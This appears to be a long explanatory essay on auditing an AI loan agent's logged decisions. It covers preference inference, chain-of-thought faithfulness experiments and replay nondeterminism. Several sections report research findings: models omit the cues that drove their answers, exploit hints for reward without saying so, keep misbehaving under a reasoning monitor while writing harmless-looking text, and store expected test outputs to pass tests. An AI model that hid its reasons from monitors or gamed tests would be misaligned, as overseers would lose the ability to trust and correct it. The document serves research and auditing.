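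| Application | Monthly income | Postcode area | Agent's decision | Income rule | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-01 | €4,200 | North | approve | approve | approve |
| B-02 | €3,600 | North | approve | approve | approve |
| B-03 | €2,400 | South | decline | decline | decline |
| B-04 | €2,100 | South | decline | decline | decline |
| B-05 | €4,000 | South | ? | approve | decline |

Both rules fit each of the first four decisions. A thousand more applications like these would not distinguish the rules, and in a city where the south is poorer, most applications will be like these. The rules predict different decisions for B-05, so if the agent declines it, the income rule is wrong.

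That still doesn't prove the postcode rule. The agent might decline anyone who has a low income or lives in the south, and the investigator would need a further case, such as an applicant from the north on €2,200, to test for that. The agent also samples its answers, so one decline of B-05 could be a fluke, and the investigator would want several runs or several such applicants. If the log contains enough high earners from the south, reading it may be sufficient. Otherwise somebody has to run an experiment by constructing the cases and putting them to the agent.

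### Revealed preference and the menu

Economists have long treated choices as evidence of preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy, without assuming anything about their satisfaction. If a shopper buys tea when coffee is also affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for tea over coffee. A consistent shopper won't buy the coffee at another time when the tea is also affordable. The theory depends on knowing the rejected options, because buying tea reveals nothing about coffee if the shop had none.

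In this sense, the entry for A-17 shows that the agent preferred declining to referring. This restates the choice but does not show why the agent preferred to decline.

Amartya Sen objected that the menu can change what a choice means. A polite guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two but takes nothing when it holds only one. The guest seems to prefer an apple to nothing in the first case and nothing to an apple in the second, which looks inconsistent unless one knows that taking the last apple is rude. Sen argued that an observer can't tell consistent from inconsistent choices without knowing something about the chooser's aims.

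The options available to an automated system can change over time. Suppose a lender removes the "refer" option in August because its loan officers are on holiday, then restores it in September. The system chooses an August decline from fewer options than a September decline, so an analyst who pools them will misread both. The log therefore has to record the options available at the time of each decision, because a link to the agent's current configuration would show only the current options.

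Changes in an agent's choices when an option is removed can be informative. The kind of preference model that Buchanan and Foster use implies that the ratio between the probabilities of the remaining options should stay the same. If an agent declines applications with probability 0.78, refers them with probability 0.20 and approves them with probability 0.02, the ratio of declines to approvals is 39 to 1. Without the option to refer, the model predicts probabilities of 0.975 for declining and 0.025 for approving. If the agent instead declines with probability 0.78 and approves with probability 0.22, the prediction is wrong, and the lender can infer that the agent had been referring applications it would otherwise approve.

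### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Computer scientists had the same problem when they tried to infer a machine's or a person's goals from behaviour. They usually describe the goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and call the task inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then as good as every other. Many less trivial reward functions usually fit too. Ng and Russell preferred those that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, but that preference is an assumption the analyst adds to the data.

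Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examined various kinds of data and found that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. They call the reward "partially identifiable" because the data rule out some candidates but can never determine which of the rest is correct. Whether this matters depends on how the analyst will use the answer. The lender can use either the income rule or the postcode rule to forecast next month's number of declines in the same city, but a declined applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know which rule produced the decision.

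The difficulty grows if the agent may be bad at pursuing its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, what the agent wants and how it turns wants into actions. Suppose a log shows an agent declining applicants from the south. The agent may want to decline them and do so competently, it may want to approve them but always do the opposite of what it wants, or it may want nothing and follow a fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because an absurd one, such as an agent that always acts against its wants, can be about as simple as the sensible one. To exclude the absurd explanations, an analyst needs assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or what mistakes it makes, and observing more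 behaviour can't provide those.

The theorems exclude only methods that infer goals from a log without making any assumptions. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often predict each other's behavior well.

### Designed choices and stated assumptions

An analyst who can choose the situations an agent faces can learn much more than one who only watches. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that the true reward can't be determined in a single fixed environment. If the analyst can vary how actions lead to results, an algorithm can recover the reward as far as theory allows, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. Putting B-05 to the agent is a small version of the same idea.

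Watching several agents pursue the same goal in different environments can also reveal that goal. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which this determines the reward up to a constant. It also proves that no number of agents is enough in some settings where part of the situation changes regardless of what the agents do.

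For decisions like the lender's, the agent's beliefs matter as much as its goals. Ignoring referrals, suppose the agent declines an applicant. If it put the risk of default at 30%, declining makes sense only if it treats a bad loan as more than 2.3 times as costly as turning away a good customer (0.7 divided by 0.3). If it put the risk at 10%, the ratio has to be above 9. Either a moderately cautious lender or an extremely cautious one could have made the same choice, and a reader can't tell which from a log that omits the agent's estimate of the risk.

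In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave language models medical cases from four areas, including heart disease and diabetes, and three options: diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. These are close to approving, declining and referring. They separately asked the models for the probability that the patient was ill. They then used the choices and probabilities to estimate how heavily each model weighed a missed illness and a deferral, relative to a false alarm. Only these relative weights can be estimated, because doubling all the weights, along with the randomness in the choices, would leave the choices unchanged.

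The models were fairly but not perfectly consistent, and all had trouble describing the costs that best explained their decisions. The method assumes that the probability a model reports is the one it acts on. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for that probability, and their results didn't change significantly.

### Preferences fitted to language models' choices

The best-known study of this kind is more ambitious. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out to find whether language models have coherent values in general. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, in both orders and several times over. To the answers they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

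P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, for example, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by fitting a curve that relates the number of lives saved in each country to utility. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

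Critics have mostly attacked the step from these choices to values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings do not replicate when the model may also answer that it is indifferent. This illustrates Sen's objection that a choice of A over B can look like a preference simply because the menu has no third option. In their own tests on five models, Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in survey questions, or asked for a number instead of a phrase. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people.

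A model's choices also depend on the purpose of the text it is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, some in response to a bare question and others as part of a task, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes held up, but the exchange rates between them shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about 25 to one, or four to one. Rewording the question or changing the temperature had far smaller effects. A lender therefore can't assume that a model will handle loans according to the values it showed on a questionnaire. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also finds that results depend on how one asks, but points out that people are inconsistent too, so the useful question is whether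 models are less consistent than people.

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistency as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. If one noisy ranking produced all the choices, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C would pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. The inconsistencies remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

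A mixture of several rankings, with the model following one of them on each occasion, often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. However, when Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, it was less accurate with five rankings than with four or fewer. Predicting how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities also took nearly five rankings. Those questions have right answers, so the extra rankings look more like competing guesses than competing values. If the lender's agent works this way, its reason for declining A-17 may differ from one run to the next.

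In all these experiments, the model is asked about outcomes it never has to deal with. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models start on whichever task they picked. They reject the label "revealed" for the choices in Gu, Wang and Han's *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compared general principles with decisions in imagined scenarios, because the models never had to deal with the outcomes. The choices in an agent's log are more like those in *AI Revealed Preferences*, since the agent carries out what it chooses.

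Wang and colleagues found that most models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task if it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative. On questions from the website Quora, more capable models also had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some of the incoherence in weaker models came from a habit of picking whichever option was in a certain position. On a second set of tasks, drawn from real occupations, the link between capability and coherence largely disappeared when the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position habit. The order of the options would therefore be worth recording in a lender's log too.

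Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features correlated with their labels may drive the choices. For example, the models avoided real estate tasks, but the cause may have been something else those tasks had in common. The same problem arises with income and postcode in lending, although the researchers had far more control over their cases than a lender has over its applicants.

A fitted preference can also predict choices well without influencing other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared entries written for an outcome the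 model ranked high with entries written for one it ranked low. The entries for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. In a separate comparison, both prompts included the same promise, but only one added that the competition was important and that the model had to perform well. Entries written under that instruction won 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better work. The judges were language models, but the entries written under the effort instruction also differed in measurable ways, such as length and vocabulary.

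*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) comes closest to the kind of design the theory requires. Three models played games about contributing to a common fund, averting a shared loss and using a common resource. The researchers varied the stakes over 500 scenarios per game so that different motives would favour different actions. A model that contributes little may give little weight to its partner's earnings, or it may plan only one step ahead. The analysis estimates both possibilities together, along with habits such as repeating the last move, and starts from the stated assumption that the player mostly does what serves its goals. In standard questionnaires, the models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, but in every game the estimated weight was close to zero.

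Abels and colleagues also tested their method on preferences they had assigned. They instructed the models to follow 24 profiles, such as caring only about the environment, and compared the estimates with the instructions. The two agreed well in each game, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. For the purely environmental profile, the estimated weight on the environment should have been 1. It was 0.99 in the shared-loss game but only 0.42 in the common-resource game. One possible reason is that holding back in the common-resource game can also raise a player's own earnings, so a selfish player may make the same move as one who cares only about the environment. Another is that the models didn't follow the instruction in that game.

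The lender could run a similar check before relying on any analysis of its log. It could instruct a test copy of loan-agent 4.1 to decline applicants by postcode, run it on a month of old applications and give the resulting log to the analysts without telling them about the instruction. If they conclude that the copy declined applicants by income, their account of A-17 is probably no more reliable.

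## Experiments on whether written reasoning matches what drove the choice

Researchers test written reasoning by planting a cause in the prompt, confirming that it changed the answer, and checking whether the model's text mentions it. The lender could test its analysts in much the same way. How the results apply to A-17, the invented application, depends on which text the lender's log contains. If the lender uses a model hosted by Anthropic or OpenAI, the log won't contain the raw chain of thought, because neither company provides it.

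### The reasoning a customer can log

When Claude reasons before it answers, its reply contains a thinking block and the answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the block contains a summary of the reasoning, not the raw text, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning called the signature. Developers can omit the summary, and it is omitted by default for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary.

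OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for o3 and o4-mini, cites safety as the reason for showing users only summaries of the models' reasoning. Developers can still request a summary, and Vercel, whose gateway forwards requests to various vendors' models, documents the option alongside an example with GPT-6 Astra. These requests can fail. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a post on OpenAI's forum, JD42 reported summaries that came back empty. Developers can get the raw reasoning from gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules this out for hosted models "for the time being".

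Some logs therefore contain no readable reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the blogger McCanna describes opening session logs that Anthropic's coding tool had saved to disk and finding a 600-character signature with no text. The lender could seal such a signature into its hash chain so that any later swap would be detected, but nobody at the lender could read it, because Anthropic keeps the key. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the signature is meant to let the service verify that Claude generated the thinking block.

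The written reason for A-17, that debt payments take up 42% of income, could be a line from the raw reasoning, a line from a summary, or a sentence the agent wrote in its answer to fill a field in the log. The entry doesn't record which, but it should, because experiments give very different results for reasoning and for answers.

### Designs that leave reasoning out and designs that want it in

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of the Agent Flight Recorder because the text varies between providers and model versions, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be something a provider's contract forbids logging. For A-17, their recorder would contain the model's proposal to decline but nothing about why the model made it.

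*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes the opposite view and asks developers to capture reasoning, including the influence of retrieved information on decisions. A harness can easily record what the agent retrieved, but an experiment is needed to test whether that material influenced the decision. A program that fills in such a field at the moment of decision can only copy what the model wrote about the influence. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* also lists the reasoning chain among the things to record, but its sample code stores only the time, session, action, phase and any error.

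Another approach is to record a reason that doesn't come from the model. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes one sealed record per decision. It contains the chain of people and agents who delegated the authority, a policy engine's decision, the policy clauses behind it, and confirmation from each system that had to enforce it. The engine is deterministic, so evaluating the same inputs again gives the same decision. For A-17, the record would show why the engine let the decline through but not why the model proposed it. Tallam states that the architecture governs actions, not model behaviour.

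Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that language models only compute associations and don't reason. They therefore propose a fixed schema for reasoning records, a separate procedure for writing them, and a ban on any lasting change to a system without such a record. This could make decisions more orderly, but if a language model still makes the choice, somebody has to test whether the record matches what drove that choice.

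### Planting a cue

In the usual test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice. The second time, the researcher adds a cue that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model answered B the first time and now answers C, the cue probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt differed. The researcher then checks whether the model's text mentions the professor. The main difficulty with written reasons is that nobody can observe the true cause of an answer directly. The test gets around this by having the researcher introduce the cause.

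Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they gave the models example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it pointed to wrong answers. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option they picked.

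In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

The largest of the 2026 studies gives higher figures. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five cues that added text changed the answer to the intended wrong option in 10,276 cases. Young then had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. Overall it did so in 69.7% of cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of the variation. A second method searched for telltale phrases first and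 sent only the unclear cases to three other models:

| What the cue claims | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
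| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods give such different results because they count different things. A phrase search counts any text that mentions the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the text relied on the professor's opinion to reach its answer. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by the second method and seventh by Sonnet's judgment. Young didn't check either method against human labels.

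Chance may also affect the lowest figure. The sixth cue only moved the wrong option to the top of the list. It changed the answer to that option in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs, so random switches are probably rare. But if as many as 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were random, the text had no influence to report in those cases, and the true rate would be nearer 50% than 35.5%.

The same model's rate can vary widely with the set-up. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged the cue 39% of the time in Chen's study, 59% in one by James Chua and Owain Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference from Chen's result to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A single "faithfulness rate" for a model is therefore little use to an auditor who doesn't know which cue and judge were used to measure it.

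Disclosure rates also depend on the type of influence. Young found that they were highest for cues that involve breaking rules and lowest for social pressure. In a study Young describes, which used 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A lender can't assume that its agent's written reasoning would mention an ordinary field like a postcode as readily as a stolen answer key.

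Young's most worrying result for decision logs is that models' reasoning mentioned the cue far more often than their final answers did. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned it about 87.5% of the time and the answers about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though answers to multiple-choice questions may be too short to discuss influences. Whatever the explanation, the raw reasoning is the text most likely to mention a cue, and customers of hosted models can't log it. Young didn't study providers' summaries of the reasoning, which might keep or drop these mentions.

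The test detects only influences that someone thought to plant. Even if the text mentions the professor, the rest of it may be invented, and it may leave out other causes. For A-17, planting a remark from a senior loan officer could show that the agent's reasons omit that kind of influence, but it could not show what caused the decline in September.

### Measures that need no particular cue

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to avoid this dependence on guessing the right cue. They define three properties of a chain of thought C that comes between a prompt P and an answer A:

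- It is sufficient if a reader who sees only the text can predict the answer. In the notation of information theory, the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- It is complete if, for someone who has read the text, the prompt adds almost nothing to the prediction, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- It is necessary if changing the text changes the answer.

Suppose the agent wrote the same sentence for 100 invented applications as it did for A-17. If it declined 90% of those from the south of the city and 40% of those from the north, the sentence is an incomplete explanation, because the postcode still helps to predict the decision.

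To estimate completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues cut the model's internal connections between the answer and either the prompt or the reasoning, and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. They also measured how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each token. As a check, they examined questions where a hint had changed a model's answer. Four language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The measures of sufficiency and sensitivity ranked the two models in the same order, but the measure of necessity based on cutting connections ranked them in the opposite order.

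With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time, so the check provides weak support. Sensitivity measurements also require the model's weights, which the lender doesn't have if it rents a hosted model.

### Cutting and altering the text

Hint tests check for causes that the written reasoning leaves out, while other experiments test whether the reasoning affects the answer at all. Tamera Lanham and colleagues began this work in 2023 by cutting Claude models' reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and rewording it. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it didn't need that half. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely by task.

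Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, explain much of that variation by difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model might ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, from 21,238 continuations:

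| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the error. The school problems in the table had altered numbers and the others had misleading sentences, so the comparison did not isolate difficulty. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. Misleading sentences in school mathematics led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time, so difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, but was weaker in a model trained to reason, which followed errors less often in general.

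Two human annotators agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the error. Whether it had ignored the error or corrected it was much less certain. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the remaining cases, and the share it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded its instructions.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the inserted error caused it, since models fail more often on hard questions even without interference. Jia and Mu acknowledge that borderline cases are ambiguous, but found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words. A right answer also doesn't prove that none of the text affected it, because the experiment alters one step and the model can still use the earlier steps and write new ones.

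The equivalent experiment for A-17 would be to change "42%" to "38%" in the agent's reasoning and let it continue. If it still declined, the decision didn't depend on that figure in the text, but the experiment wouldn't show what it did depend on. The experiment also requires the raw reasoning and a way to make the model continue from it, neither of which a summary provides.

### Which sentence mattered

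*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of each reasoning step without altering any of them. The model finishes the text 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and the paper compares how often each set reaches the model's original answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible error in the position of a point raised the share of runs reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%. An earlier sentence that reads almost the same, about a possible error in the problem set-up, made no difference.

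Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps by reading the reasoning. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. A model trained for the task did quite well when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer but poorly when it ended in a right one. A human auditor who tries to pick out the decisive sentence in a log has no obvious advantage over these models.

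A step can score zero in this test and still be necessary if the model would have written an equivalent step in nearly every continuation without it. The same caution applies to a broader finding by Du and colleagues. When they switched on a small model's thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", but each continuation from the first step includes all the reasoning that follows, so the model may still depend on writing that reasoning.

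Du and colleagues also found that more steps mattered on harder problems, which agrees with the result from inserted errors. On the hardest mathematics sets, nearly every response contained at least one step that mattered.

### From average rates to one entry

Someone disputing A-17 wants to know whether one particular text is faithful, and a rate of 70% for the model doesn't settle that. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines individual cases. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful, looking for signs such as skipped steps, one-sided selection of evidence and arguments built backwards from a conclusion. They judged 185 of the 790 texts that ended in a correct answer, or 23%, to be unfaithful.

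The experts usually agreed with each other, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see what had happened inside the model. Their labels record visible signs of unfaithfulness, so they miss a false account that is smooth and consistent. The sentence about A-17 would probably pass as faithful because it has one step, its arithmetic is right and its conclusion is consistent with the rule. Shen and colleagues also tested eleven automatic methods against these labels and found that unfaithful reasoning was harder to detect in more advanced models.

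### Full explanation and useful warning

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) generalize from results like these. They hold that a faithful explanation must name every factor that made an important difference and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer. They argue that chains of thought often fail this test because a language model processes many things in parallel and may reach one answer by several routes, while the text can only describe one sequence of steps. For example, when researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school.

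Barez and colleagues defend holding models to this standard even though people also invent reasons after the fact. They argue that one can check a professional's account against documents and other evidence, whereas many systems present a model's account without any check. They also used a language model to classify a sample of 1,000 papers about chain of thought, and it classified 21.7% as depending on the written reasoning being a true account of the computation. Among 35 medical papers, the figure was 40%.

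Scott Emmons and colleagues, among others, argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can help a reader catch misbehaviour without explaining the whole computation, as long as it reveals something relevant often enough. Researchers call this property monitorability, and OpenAI researchers published tests of it the same year in *Monitoring monitorability*.

The more records a reader has, the less often the written reasoning needs to disclose the real cause of a choice to be useful. If the lender's agent declines people because of their postcode and its reasoning discloses this in one of every 20 such cases, someone who reads only the text for A-17 has a 95% chance of finding no disclosure. A monitor that reads every such decline has a 95% chance of finding at least one disclosure within 59 cases, provided the disclosures are independent. Finding one would justify investigating the agent,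 but it wouldn't establish why the agent declined A-17.

The second part of the reply is that when a model can't do a hard task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps contribute to the result, and it's difficult to plan elaborate misconduct without leaving traces. Du and colleagues cite Emmons and Sydney Von Arx of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it. Hint experiments don't contradict this, because copying a professor's answer requires no intermediate steps, and they test the kind of influence that is easiest to leave out of the written reasoning.

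The studies by Jia and Mu and by Du and colleagues give the reply some support, since text mattered more on harder problems in both. But the models they tested had at most nine billion parameters, and the tasks were exam questions and puzzles, not decisions by agents. Barez and colleagues also point to experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, improved models' results. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from what the words mean.

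Even on this view, the text for A-17 is weak evidence. Dividing €1,050 by €2,500 and comparing the result with 40% is so easy that a model could decide the case without writing anything. Difficulty also depends on the model, because Jia and Mu measure it by the model's own accuracy. A task that requires written steps from this year's agent may not require them from next year's. After upgrading to a better model, the lender could see equally sensible reasons in the log but have less basis for relying on them.

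A model can rely on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out a cause. The agent might use the written debt share to reach its decision and also be influenced by the postcode, which the text doesn't mention. Inserting an error into the text would then correctly show that the text matters, and planting a cue would correctly show that it is incomplete.

### Reasoning text under training pressure

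How much a reader can infer from a chain of thought also depends on how the developer trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If only the final answer affects the score, training does not directly push the chain of thought to look respectable or to be candid. In Chen's experiments, models that learned to exploit planted hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

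The problem is worse if a model's training score also depends on its written reasoning. If a monitor deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, found that models trained against such a monitor could keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked harmless.

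After such training, the absence of a warning sign means much less. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the postcode caused the decline of A-17. If the agent's reasoning mentions the postcode in 30% of the cases where it is the cause, and never otherwise, a text that doesn't mention it lowers the estimate to 15%. If training has reduced the mentions to 2% of such cases, the same text lowers the estimate only to 19.7%.

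Developers can create this pressure by accident, for example if the scoring program receives the whole transcript instead of just the answer. The lender could do the same by adjusting its agent based on loan officers' ratings of the written reasons. Officers would presumably favour short reasons that cite a rule, and the agent would produce more of them whether or not the rule drove its decisions. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose covers a model's adaptation as well as its use, so it could record whether anyone scored the reasoning text and at what stage.

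Jia and colleagues tried to improve the written reasoning without scoring it. During training, they blocked or weakened the prompt's direct influence on the answer, so that putting relevant information into the reasoning would help the model more. In one task, models could pass a set of visible software tests by storing the expected outputs instead of repairing the program. The training changes made this shortcut more visible in the reasoning. The models had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The lender could use this method only if it trained the model itself.

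## Rerunning a logged decision with one fact changed

The applicant in the invented application A-17 suspects that the postcode led to the decline, and the agent's written reason can't show whether it did. If the lender's log contains everything the agent received, an investigator can test this more directly by giving the agent the same application with a different postcode and seeing what it decides.

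### What a replay needs

A replay runs a logged decision again from its stored inputs, model version and settings. The entry for A-17 looked fairly detailed, but it falls well short of this:

| Needed for a replay | What the entry for A-17 holds | Consequence of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and harness | "loan-agent 4.1", the lender's own label | The rerun may test a different system |
| Full prompt | The application's fields, without the agent's instructions | The agent may weigh the same facts differently |
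| Retrieved documents | A hash of three bank statements, stored elsewhere | The hash can identify the statements but not replace them |
| Results of tool calls | None | A new credit check may return a new figure |
| Sampling settings | Temperature only | Other settings can exclude unlikely tokens from the draw |
| Random numbers | None | Nobody can repeat the original draw |
| Hardware and serving software | None | The model's arithmetic may round differently |

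During a replay, the harness should return the logged results of the agent's tool calls instead of contacting the real systems. Otherwise, each of 200 reruns might send a real refusal letter. A lender that rents a hosted model usually can't access the items in the last two rows, because the vendor controls them.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

The same prompt often gives different text even at temperature zero, where it should always give the same text because the software always takes the most likely token and needs no random numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens.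 Then 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. If a machine keeps three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums according to the batch size. How busy the server was at 10:32 on 14 September could therefore have changed the last digits of the probabilities for A-17. If two tokens are almost equally likely, those digits determine which one is picked, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the routines used to generate text avoid the problem of parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is the more common explanation. When its researchers switched to routines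 that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Besides batch size, results can also vary because a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored computations from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and compared the model's raw scores for the next token bit by bit. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every kind of test. In one of them, the scores computed while the model generated text matched those computed when it read the same text back in only 5 of 384 comparisons. An investigator who feeds a logged answer back into the model to recalculate its propensity also switches from generating the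 text to reading it.

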